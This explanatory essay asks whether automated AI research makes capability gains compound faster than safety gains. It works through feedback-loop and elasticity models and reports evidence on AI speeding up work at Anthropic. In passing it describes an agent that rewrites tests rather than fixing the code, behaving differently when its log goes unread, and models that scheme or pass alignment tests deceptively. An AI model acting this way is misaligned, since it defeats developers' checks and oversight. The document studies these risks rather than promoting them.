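# Do capability gains compound in automated AI research while safety gains do not?

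## What is the argument, and what does a reader need to know first?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The work includes writing training code, running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. For most of the field's history, people did all of this. By 2026 the leading AI companies had handed a good part of it to their own models, so the old theoretical question of what happens when AI improves AI became a practical one. When AI systems do the research, a better system speeds up the work of building the next one. Some people who work on AI safety also conclude that this process favours making systems powerful over making them trustworthy. Others think that conclusion rests on a mistake about what makes a researcher productive.

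### The terms

Capability is what an AI system can do. The capability that matters most in this debate is skill at AI research, such as finding the bug that ruins a training run. Alignment is the degree to which a system does what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. A system can easily have one without the other. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. That took some skill, but it is not what the developer wanted. An agent that fixes the program when someone reads its log, and rewrites the tests when no one does, is even worse aligned.

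Safety research is work on alignment, on detecting alignment failures and on limiting the harm they cause. A monitor that scans the agent's log for rewritten tests would be a small example. An automated researcher is an AI agent that carries out research tasks with little human help. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an early one, a system that generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop.

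A feedback loop is a process whose output later becomes an input to the same process. Computer chips are a standard example, because better chips run better design tools, which help engineers design the next chips. Compounding is growth in which each gain raises the size or speed of later gains. Savings compound if the interest stays in the account, but putting ten dollars a month in a jar doesn't make later additions any larger. A feedback loop can compound weakly or briefly. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, "positive feedback does not imply runaway growth", since computing power, data, human decisions and diminishing returns may limit growth.

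### The argument in four steps

1. AI systems do a growing share of AI research.
2. When a system becomes more capable, it becomes a better researcher, and later research goes faster.
3. When a system becomes better aligned, its research speed stays the same.
4. Therefore an equal effort buys a lasting rise in speed if it goes into capability, and a single step forward if it goes into alignment.

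Suppose every project in a laboratory, whether on capability or alignment, takes ten weeks at the start. Each finished capability project makes the automated researcher 10 percent faster, while each finished alignment project only makes the system better aligned. Ten alignment projects in a row take 100 weeks, and the eleventh takes another ten. Ten capability projects in a row take about 68 weeks, because each one shortens the next. The researcher is then about 2.6 times as fast (1.1¹⁰), so the eleventh capability project takes less than four weeks.

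Alignment projects can use that extra speed too. Premise 3 is about what an alignment gain does for research, so it allows for capability gains speeding up safety research as much as everything else. In the example, a laboratory that wants twenty alignment results needs 200 weeks if it starts on them immediately, and about 145 if it does ten capability projects first. So even people who care only about alignment have a reason to delay it, and by the time they start, the system they must align is much more capable.

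Premise 2 is less secure than it looks because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, a model can improve at general tasks without improving at whatever is slowing research down. Premise 3 differs from the others in that it sets the effect of alignment on research speed at exactly zero, and almost no effect is exactly zero. The conclusion still holds if premise 3 is weakened to say that an alignment gain speeds up research less than a capability gain that takes the same resources. The conclusion is then a matter of degree, and the sizes of the two effects have to be measured.

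### From Good to Lermen

The idea that a capable enough machine would design better machines goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In this account, control affects whether the explosion is good news but not how fast it goes. This is roughly premise 3, though Good doesn't state it.

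In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky turned Good's deduction into a question about returns, asking how much better a mind gets at thinking when it puts its thinking into improving itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) brought the idea closer to present-day companies by requiring only a system that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI developer, not one that is better than everyone at everything. The open question is whether such systems would improve their own software faster than good ideas run out, even with a fixed stock of chips.

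The same month, March 2025, Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* added a safety loop to the familiar capabilities loop. In the capabilities loop, access to more capable AI drives further progress in capability. In the safety loop, *safe* access to more capable AI improves the means of keeping AI safe, including methods for making systems safe, ways of judging risk, and the ability to hold development back. Those improvements give people safe access to stronger systems, so safety gains also feed back into further safety gains. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to restrain it, and expects disaster if safety work stays dependent on human labour while capability work does not, at least if the alignment problem is fairly hard and nobody slows development much.

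*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026), a position paper from June, comes closest to the argument in its present form. It makes three claims. One concerns oversight. Ten thousand agents, each producing a thousand tokens (word-sized pieces of text) per second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly ten thousand times what a thousand full-time reviewers could read. The other two claims directly concern compounding, and Lermen treats them separately.

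Under the name self-amplification, Lermen argues that automated research most directly improves the ability to do research. If *C* is that ability at time *t*, and the output of research is proportional to it, then

dC/dt = kC, which gives C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ,

where C₀ is the starting ability and *k* a constant. This is exponential growth. With *k* at 0.1 per month, to pick a number, ability doubles about every seven months. The model assumes away slow experiments, finite data, limited hardware and diminishing returns, as Lermen says openly.

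AI progress already looks exponential, an objection Lermen also raises. The computing power available to laboratories has doubled about every seven months, and better algorithms have halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight. Together, these trends double effective computing power every 3.7 months. Lermen answers that this growth came from outside the researchers, who did not become smarter or faster as they got more chips. That is a real difference in mechanism, but it does not establish that the new growth would be faster than the old. Whether it would be depends on *k*, which Lermen does not estimate.

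Lermen's other claim, asymmetric speed-up, is that automation will help capability research much more than alignment research. Lermen reasons that capability work has clean scores and easily verified results, that a system may notice a test of its alignment and behave well only for that test, and that alignment research still has open conceptual questions, starting with what it means for a system to be aligned. These reasons don't concern feedback, and Lermen nowhere argues that an alignment gain leaves research speed unchanged. The argument that the gap compounds because capability amplifies itself while alignment lags combines Lermen's two claims, but it also needs premise 3, for which the paper gives no evidence. If anything, the paper hints at the opposite, because Lermen thinks humans could oversee so much automated research only with the help of a reliable, aligned AI overseer, which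 would be a product of alignment research.

### Three arguments that resemble it

People often give other reasons for expecting safety to fall behind, and these can be right or wrong independently of the feedback argument.

One concern is about measurement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that automation could speed up both capabilities and safety research, but that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. A perfect score for alignment would remove this concern, since automated researchers could work towards it as they do towards any other score. The feedback argument would still apply, because alignment results would arrive faster but would not make the researchers any faster.

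The feedback argument is about how much progress a unit of effort produces, which is a separate question from how labour, money and computing power are divided between capability and safety. It would apply even if the two budgets were equal, and would then give the laboratory a reason to favour capability again. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), fierce competition pushes most human and AI labour into capability and into fending off rivals. It also gives each generation of AI less time to do safety research before its successors replace it. If development goes twice as fast, systems of any given ability have half as long. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast a laboratory should develop AI, includes a scenario in which half of all computing power goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. Those shares are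 assumptions, and a board or a government could change the real ones. The model also shows how easily premise 3 can be assumed without notice, because the function it uses for a system's research productivity depends on capability alone.

Another argument is that alignment is the harder problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches a programme in which each generation of agents works with humans to research how to align the next. Before deploying a new agent, the team needs a trustworthy estimate of the probability that it is scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing goals of its own. The hope is that each generation will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that aligning it remains feasible. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that anyone can automate all of alignment research, because building the AI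 that will do all later alignment research is itself alignment work, which humans have to get right.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides some evidence on the more tractable problems. It tested automated researchers on ten known failures. The human baseline was 28 people, each with at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on the failure in question. The paper warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Difficulty is separate from compounding. It measures only how much work a problem takes. Compounding research can solve even a very hard problem, and safety research can fail to solve a fairly easy one in time if capabilities compound faster.

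A reader can therefore reject premise 3 and go on believing that automation favours capability, on any of these other grounds.

### How much of the research AI already does

Premise 1 has the most direct evidence, nearly all of it from the AI companies themselves. In figures that Chan and colleagues collect, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its research and development work that AI completes under only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. OpenAI says its staff use AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company", and Google says AI has a part in almost all work that involves writing code.

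These are self-reports from firms with products to sell, and Chan and colleagues, who include people from OpenAI and Anthropic, call the available reporting incomplete and uneven. The share of code written by models is clearly rising, but its effect on the pace of research is much less clear. A laboratory whose models write four-fifths of its code is not necessarily doing research five times as fast, because somebody still has to decide what is worth coding and whether the results mean anything. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for AI progress to speed itself up, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

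Most of what is known about researchers' views on this comes from interviews. Two earlier studies questioned eight and five people. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

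Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that it would amplify every other risk, and 17 transcripts included the fear that regulation and human understanding would fall behind. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although 16 transcripts include technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. To explain this difference, company researchers said that talking about automated AI research is professionally risky in academia, and sceptics said that companies answerable to investors have a motive to exaggerate.

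The figures on secrecy don't quite match. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 people expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. In the detailed results, 20 people gave a clear view on whether companies would release research-capable models, and half of those 20 expected the models to stay internal.

Field and colleagues did not draw a random sample. Ten participants came through referrals and through contacts from an AI safety training programme, which may well have raised the number of worried researchers. The interviews also took place before most of the 2026 figures existed. The interviews show that many informed people take the capability loop seriously, but they provide very little evidence for or against premise 3. The closest concern the study counts is that commercial incentives compete with safety, which appears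 in three transcripts and is really the argument about money.

### The replies

Some critics question premise 2, doubting that capability gains compound for long once good ideas and computing power become scarce. The main reply disputes premise 3. An agent that follows instructions and reports its results honestly wastes less time, so alignment may be part of what makes an AI researcher productive. Forethought lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to behave as they want, among the biggest software advances in the usefulness of language models. This method is ordinarily considered an alignment technique. A related reply is that laboratories delegate only the work they trust a system to do, so a better-aligned system gets more to do. However, monitoring and restrictions take time and computing power away from research, which counts against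 both replies.

Another reply grants premise 3 but says that a more capable researcher is also better at safety research, so safety speeds up too. This is in tension with the main reply, because if alignment work does make research faster, it also speeds up capability research, and safety may end up no further ahead than it was. Some would drop the picture of a race because they think safety only has to reach a certain level before a certain capability arrives. Aviation and cars also had to become safe while they were growing, so we can use them to check whether safety work slowed growth or helped it.

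## When do capability gains compound?

Premise 2 is that a more capable system does research faster. For gains to compound, the system's research speed has to increase faster than the difficulty of the work. In the earlier example, each capability project made the automated researcher 10 percent faster, and all the projects were the same size. If each project is instead 10 percent bigger than the last, the researcher speeds up exactly as fast as the work grows, so every project still takes ten weeks. The feedback loop then only keeps progress from slowing down. Most of the dispute about premise 2 is over how quickly the work gets harder.

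### A loop made of elasticities

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. If a laboratory hires 1 percent more researchers and gets 0.5 percent more results, the elasticity of results to researchers is 0.5. Doubling the number of researchers would then raise results by about 41 percent, because 2^0.5 is about 1.41.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build the research loop out of elasticities. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which is high when it takes little computing power to train a model to a given standard. Better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The loop then has three steps:

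1. Better algorithms raise capability, because the same chips can now train a stronger model.
2. The stronger model raises research output, so the laboratory finds more improvements each month.
3. Those improvements add to algorithmic efficiency, and the loop begins again.

Efficiency also affects research output directly, and did so long before AI did any research. Past discoveries can make new ones easier by supplying tools and ideas, or harder by using up the easy ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity of this direct effect is well below one, so steady progress has required more and more research effort.

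A 1 percent gain in efficiency passes through two elasticities on its way round the AI loop, so the strength of that loop is their product. Adding the direct path gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as people or chips:

(research output to efficiency, directly) + (research output to capability × capability to efficiency) > 1

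Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.3, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8 percent, and a 1 percent gain in capability raises research output by 0.5 percent. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.7, and progress fades unless the laboratory keeps adding people and chips. If AI becomes useful enough to raise the 0.5 to 1, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up without such additions.

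The threshold is one because growth is a percentage. When efficiency doubles, the improvement per month must also double to keep percentage growth the same, and it does so when the total elasticity is one.

### Fading, exponential and accelerating growth

Forethought's toy model starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month on a fixed stock of chips. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up, stays steady or slows down depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

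| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | Total elasticity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | about 0.4 | fading |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | exponential |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | about 1.4 | accelerating |

The answer depends on whether each doubling needs more than twice the work of the last. Diminishing returns alone don't settle it, because ideas get harder to find in all three rows. In the bottom row, the doubling times add up to eight months, so the arithmetic gives infinite progress at that point. A real system would reach some physical limit before then.

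Forethought estimated how many times software doubles for each doubling of all the research work done so far. If AI does all of the research, twice the software means twice the workforce, and progress accelerates when this number is above one. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Image recognition is the most relevant of these, but its range ran from 0.8 to 2.4, so progress could still fade. After allowing for improvements that these measures miss, Forethought's best guess was between 1 and 4. It lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because growing computing power may have caused some of the past progress.

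Progress could still be very fast even while it slows down. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the return is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which makes software about 30 times better in under a year. With a return of 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### How strong is the loop today?

AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate how much it contributes. They rearranged their condition into three factors whose product must exceed one: the return to research effort, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

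They estimated the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and computing power, so the return is about one. They measured the response of capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Scores have risen by about seven points with each tripling of training compute (the slope is 6.5 per unit of natural logarithm). They assume that better algorithms count for as much as more compute, so one point on the index corresponds to about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency.

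With a return of one, research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep the pace constant. A one-point gain takes 15 percent growth in efficiency, so the threshold is met if the stronger model itself adds at least 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

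Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. There was no firm evidence then that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, or roughly 60 percent of the gain required for the loop.

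The fourfold figure is the weakest part of this calculation. It comes from a survey of Anthropic's own staff about Claude Mythos Preview, which is not the model the 16 points come from, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that the speed-up is closer to 1.55 times. Over the same 16 points, that is less than 3 percent per point. Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also uses computing power, which faster engineers don't increase.

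However, 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and the condition depends on the latest point, which is probably worth more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions in which Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers 50 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time in April 2026. The share of OpenAI's research compute that went to its internal coding models also grew a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that its staff find AI more useful than before.

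The threshold is uncertain too. It is based on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but another estimate, which covers every stage of development, puts the growth at tenfold. If the other inputs stay the same, tenfold growth lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. A slower estimate of 2.5-fold growth raises the threshold to about 18 percent. The calibration therefore gives some reason to think the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but using the published tenfold estimate would reverse that result. Cunningham and colleagues call it a rough calculation and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

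### Fast progress is different from self-amplifying progress

The calibration assumes that what AI contributes to research reaches the next model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes this a separate quantity. Recursive gain, *a*, is how much a small improvement in research capability could raise later research productivity if nothing got lost on the way. Operational closure, χ, is the share of that gain that survives testing and integration and reaches the next system. Frontier hardening, σ, is how much harder the same small improvement makes further progress. Together they give a reproduction number:

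R = χa / σ

R is similar to the number epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person infects. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 6 percent, half of that gain survives, and the remaining problems become 2 percent harder. Then R is 0.5 × 6 / 2, or 1.5, and small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If only a quarter of the gain survives, R is 0.75 and the effects of small gains die away, even though the AI is equally capable in both cases.

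Closure can be high even when people check and integrate the AI's work, as long as they do so efficiently. Human review can become a bottleneck as the volume of work rises. A fully autonomous system has low closure if most of its output fails evaluation.

The speed of research does not appear in the formula. A laboratory that doubles its budget may find improvements twice as fast, but it also uses up the easier ones twice as fast, and in Burtsev's model the two effects cancel. More money and chips can therefore make progress very fast while R stays below one. A loop with R just above one, by contrast, amplifies gains so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress.

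Even with an unlimited budget, each cycle of an amplifying loop takes at least as long as the laboratory needs to turn an improvement into a working successor. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the amplification can at best double about every ten months. The laboratory can speed this up only by shortening the cycle or raising R.

In Burtsev's simulations, feedback can speed up progress considerably even if R never rises above one. Without feedback, it takes 24 years to reach broadly capable AI and 96 years to reach a much higher level. With weak feedback that keeps R from rising above one, the first milestone arrives about 3 years sooner and the second about 22 years sooner. In the most extreme scenario, the second milestone comes less than six months after the first. These aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys and the feedback strengths to show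 different patterns. R eventually falls below one in every scenario because any given research approach has a limited number of discoveries left, though a new approach could raise it again.

If laboratories learn from each other's advances, R can also be below one at each laboratory but above one across the industry. An estimate based on Anthropic's staff alone, such as the 9 percent figure, leaves out whatever other companies gain from Anthropic's work and pass back.

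*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) draws a similar distinction based on how much work each improvement takes. Recursive self-improvement, in this account, requires each system to help produce a successor that can make comparable further improvements with less work. Improvements can arrive faster without meeting this test if more machines and better sharing of results make up for the extra work each one takes. When laboratories move work from people to machines, human effort per improvement can fall while total computation rises. Anyone counting only human hours would then think research was getting easier.

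### Experiments, people and ideas

The most concrete objection to compounding is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. In 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to work other than the final training of its released models. If a thousand more automated researchers have to wait for the same chips, they add little. As those chips approach full use, a given gain in capability raises research output by less.

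Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could spend much longer designing each experiment and stop a run as soon as its result is clear. These replies show that researchers can get more useful experiments from the same chips, but not how many more. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how well research labour can replace experimental compute, and its findings were inconclusive.

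Many algorithmic advances have helped mainly at large scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until someone has enough chips to exploit it. Past progress in algorithms would then be a poor guide to what automated researchers could achieve with fixed hardware. However, researchers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small training runs.

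Training also takes time, often months for the largest models. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a thirtyfold gain, a training run could take a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. This would delay acceleration rather than prevent it, as long as training runs can keep getting shorter.

People may also be a bottleneck as long as they have to decide what is worth coding. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) argues that AI is a long way from removing this constraint. OpenAI's models completed, without help, 86 percent of the company's internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, whereas Naam, extrapolating from public benchmarks, would have expected that success rate on tasks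 of at least four hours. Fully automated research would require an AI to complete many such tasks in sequence over weeks or months.

This is good evidence that full automation hasn't arrived, but the loop doesn't need it. An engineer who corrects an AI twice an hour may still work much faster than one without AI. As AI takes over other tasks, researchers can also spend more time on the tasks that slow the whole process. These bottlenecks limit the total gain, but the limit rises as fewer tasks require people.

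Another worry is that ideas are running out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour kept producing gains for much longer, at about $2,500 for each further 1 percent of speed. Cunningham and colleagues interpret this as the agents quickly using up the easiest improvements. Some kinds of improvement also have a ceiling. If code already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, research can at most double the code's speed.

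The experiment shows what happens when a laboratory spends more on the same agents. Gains compound only if the next generation of agents can find improvements that are too hard for the current one. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, expects that it will. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went in a few years from failing at addition to solving famous problems, largely by being extremely persistent. In the same debate, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. Both findings can be true, as in Sunehag's account, and the second is a reason to doubt that the acceleration could continue without more money and chips.

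### Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled

The best evidence on whether AI has already changed the pace of progress is newer than these estimates. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 to allow for doubts about the method.

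METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it, but called this estimate very uncertain. Most of this came from people working with AI, though The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's view that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", and METR saw some signs of this. In informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The gap between 12 and 1.9 also shows that workers' sense of their own speed is a poor guide to the pace of a whole company, which is another reason to distrust the fourfold figure in the calibration.

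A doubling of pace that has lasted about a year is what premise 2 predicts, but it doesn't show that the loop is self-sustaining. Let *L* be the product of the three factors in the calibration. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if *L* is above one. If staff and chips keep growing at steady rates, the same equations imply that a loop with *L* below one eventually multiplies the pace of capability progress by 1/(1 − *L*). An *L* of 0.5 would double the pace and keep it there. The calibration's 9 percent, against its 15 percent threshold, makes *L* about 0.6, which would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast. A loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore produce roughly a doubling. A loop with *L* above one would also double the pace before increasing it further, and one year of data isn't enough to distinguish the two.

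According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and later about 1.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR then estimated 1.9. The pace seems to be still increasing, though the rise may partly reflect better data. METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's second one because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

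Naam, writing before METR published, read the evidence differently. Naam thought that progress had not visibly accelerated and that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. With the fourfold survey figure, it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger, but with Redwood Research's guess of 1.55, it would have to be 5 to 6 times stronger, which is at the lower end of Naam's range. So a good part of this disagreement is about how much faster AI makes Anthropic's staff.

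METR's report weakens Naam's claim that there was no acceleration, at least for one company and one kind of task. The public evidence is less clear. In May 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compared the two versions of the index. Outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend on Epoch's version, but on Anthropic's version it represented about six months of progress in two. Todd's best guess was that the versions differ because Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks. Those tasks are closer to AI research, so they are the better guide to this loop. But METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because such tasks are also easy to verify. METR also noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

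Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in chips, data or ideas that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that finding because it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

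## What changes when safety is added to the model?

The models so far include capability but not safety, so they can't show whether safety falls behind when capability compounds. The model below adds an equation for safety. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

### Two stocks

Call capability C and safety S. Safety here means the accumulated knowledge that safety research has produced. Both are stocks, meaning quantities that build up over time like water in a bath. AI systems do the research that adds to them:

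dC/dt = k · C^a

dS/dt = m · C^b

The constants k and m are the basic speeds of the two kinds of research, and they depend on how many people and chips each gets. The exponent a is the elasticity of capability research to capability. It plays the same role as the total elasticity in the last section, so capability accelerates by itself if a is above one. Lermen's exponential growth is the case where a equals one. The exponent b is the corresponding elasticity for safety research, which measures how much a more capable AI helps with it.

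Neither equation has S on its right-hand side. This is the strict form of premise 3, in which safety does not speed up any research.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives the safety gained for each unit of capability:

dS/dC = (m/k) · C^(b − a)

Calendar time no longer appears in the equation. Suppose C starts at 1, S starts at 0, k and m are both 0.05 a month, and capability grows a hundredfold.

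| a | b | Months until C = 100 | S when C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 360 | 99 |
| 1 | 1 | 92 | 99 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 36 | 99 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 92 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 36 | 18 |

When the two elasticities, a and b, are equal, safety reaches 99 by the time capability (C) reaches 100, whether that takes three years or thirty. When b is 0.5 lower than a, safety reaches only 18, again regardless of speed. For example, with a at 1.5 and b at 1, the first small gain in capability brings an equal gain in safety, but by the time C is 100, each further unit of capability brings only a tenth of a unit of safety. Adding up the safety gains as C rises from 1 to 100 gives 2 × (√100 − 1), or 18.

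Neither fast progress nor premise 3 opens a gap on its own. Safety has no effect on research speed in any row of the table, yet it keeps up wherever a more capable AI helps both kinds of research equally. The gap comes from b being lower than a, which is Lermen's claim about asymmetric speed-up. An argument that safety must fall behind because only capability feeds back into research speed leaves out its most important step, that b is lower than a.

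With a smaller budget but equal elasticities, safety stays at a roughly constant fraction of capability, whereas with a lower elasticity that fraction shrinks as capability grows. If m is a tenth of k and the elasticities are equal, safety reaches 9.9 when C is 100 and about 1,000 when C is 10,000. If the budgets are equal and b is lower than a by 0.5, safety is 18 percent of capability when C is 100 and 2 percent when C is 10,000. In the extreme case where AI gives safety research no help (b is 0) and a is 1.5, S never rises above 2, however capable the systems become.

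### Lasting gains and one-off gains

Premise 3 does affect what a single discovery is worth. Suppose a and b both equal one, and a discovery at the start makes the AI 10 percent more capable, so that C begins at 1.1. On the day when C would have reached 100, it is 110, and safety is 108.9 instead of 99. The initial gain of 0.1 in capability has grown to 10 and has also raised safety by 9.9. If the discovery had added 0.1 to safety instead, that gain would still be 0.1 on the same day, with S at 99.1 and C at 100.

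This comparison is by date, and the order reverses if we compare safety at a given level of capability. The laboratory with the capability discovery reaches C = 100 sooner, but with S at 98.9, because it skipped the safety research it would have done while C rose from 1 to 1.1. The laboratory with the safety discovery reaches C = 100 with S at 99.1. A capability gain therefore produces more safety by next year, but slightly less relative to the capability of the system that exists then. Using the feedback argument to justify putting off alignment work relies on the comparison by date.

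Whether the head start grows or shrinks as a percentage depends on a. It stays at 10 percent when a is 1. By the time C would have reached 100 without it, the head start has grown to about 16 percent if a is 1.1 and shrunk to about 2.5 percent if a is 0.7. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so gains in that model also grow or fade as percentages. A gain that fades in this sense can still grow in absolute terms. When a is 0.7, the head start here reaches about 25 times its original size.

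### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues also model a stock that benefits from the loop without contributing to it, but theirs is a type of AI capability rather than safety. They distinguish narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which produces economic value elsewhere. Better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capability feeds back into the search for algorithms, so broad capability, in their word, "dangles". The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms is the same as before, with narrow capability in place of capability as a whole, and it doesn't depend on broad capability.

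A dangling quantity can still accelerate. Broad capability accelerates if algorithms do and each 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency keeps raising broad capability by the same percentage. That percentage may shrink, for example if the data needed for broader skills runs out. Cunningham and colleagues account for this with a superelasticity, which is the percentage change in an elasticity when the input rises by 1 percent. Suppose the total elasticity for algorithms is 1.1, and each 1 percent gain in efficiency makes the elasticity of broad capability 0.2 percent smaller. Adding the superelasticity of -0.2 to 1.1 gives 0.9, which is below 1, so broad capability slows down while algorithms speed up.

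Safety behaves in much the same way in the two-stock model. When b is 0.5 lower than a, safety (S) grows roughly as the square root of capability (C), so its percentage growth rate is about half that of capability. If capability growth accelerates, safety growth also accelerates, but from a lower rate.

Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow acceleration to come sooner, mostly in tasks that are easy to verify, such as mathematics and software. They think it could also spill over into other tasks, because a narrow system might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with everything. A spillover into safety research would raise b.

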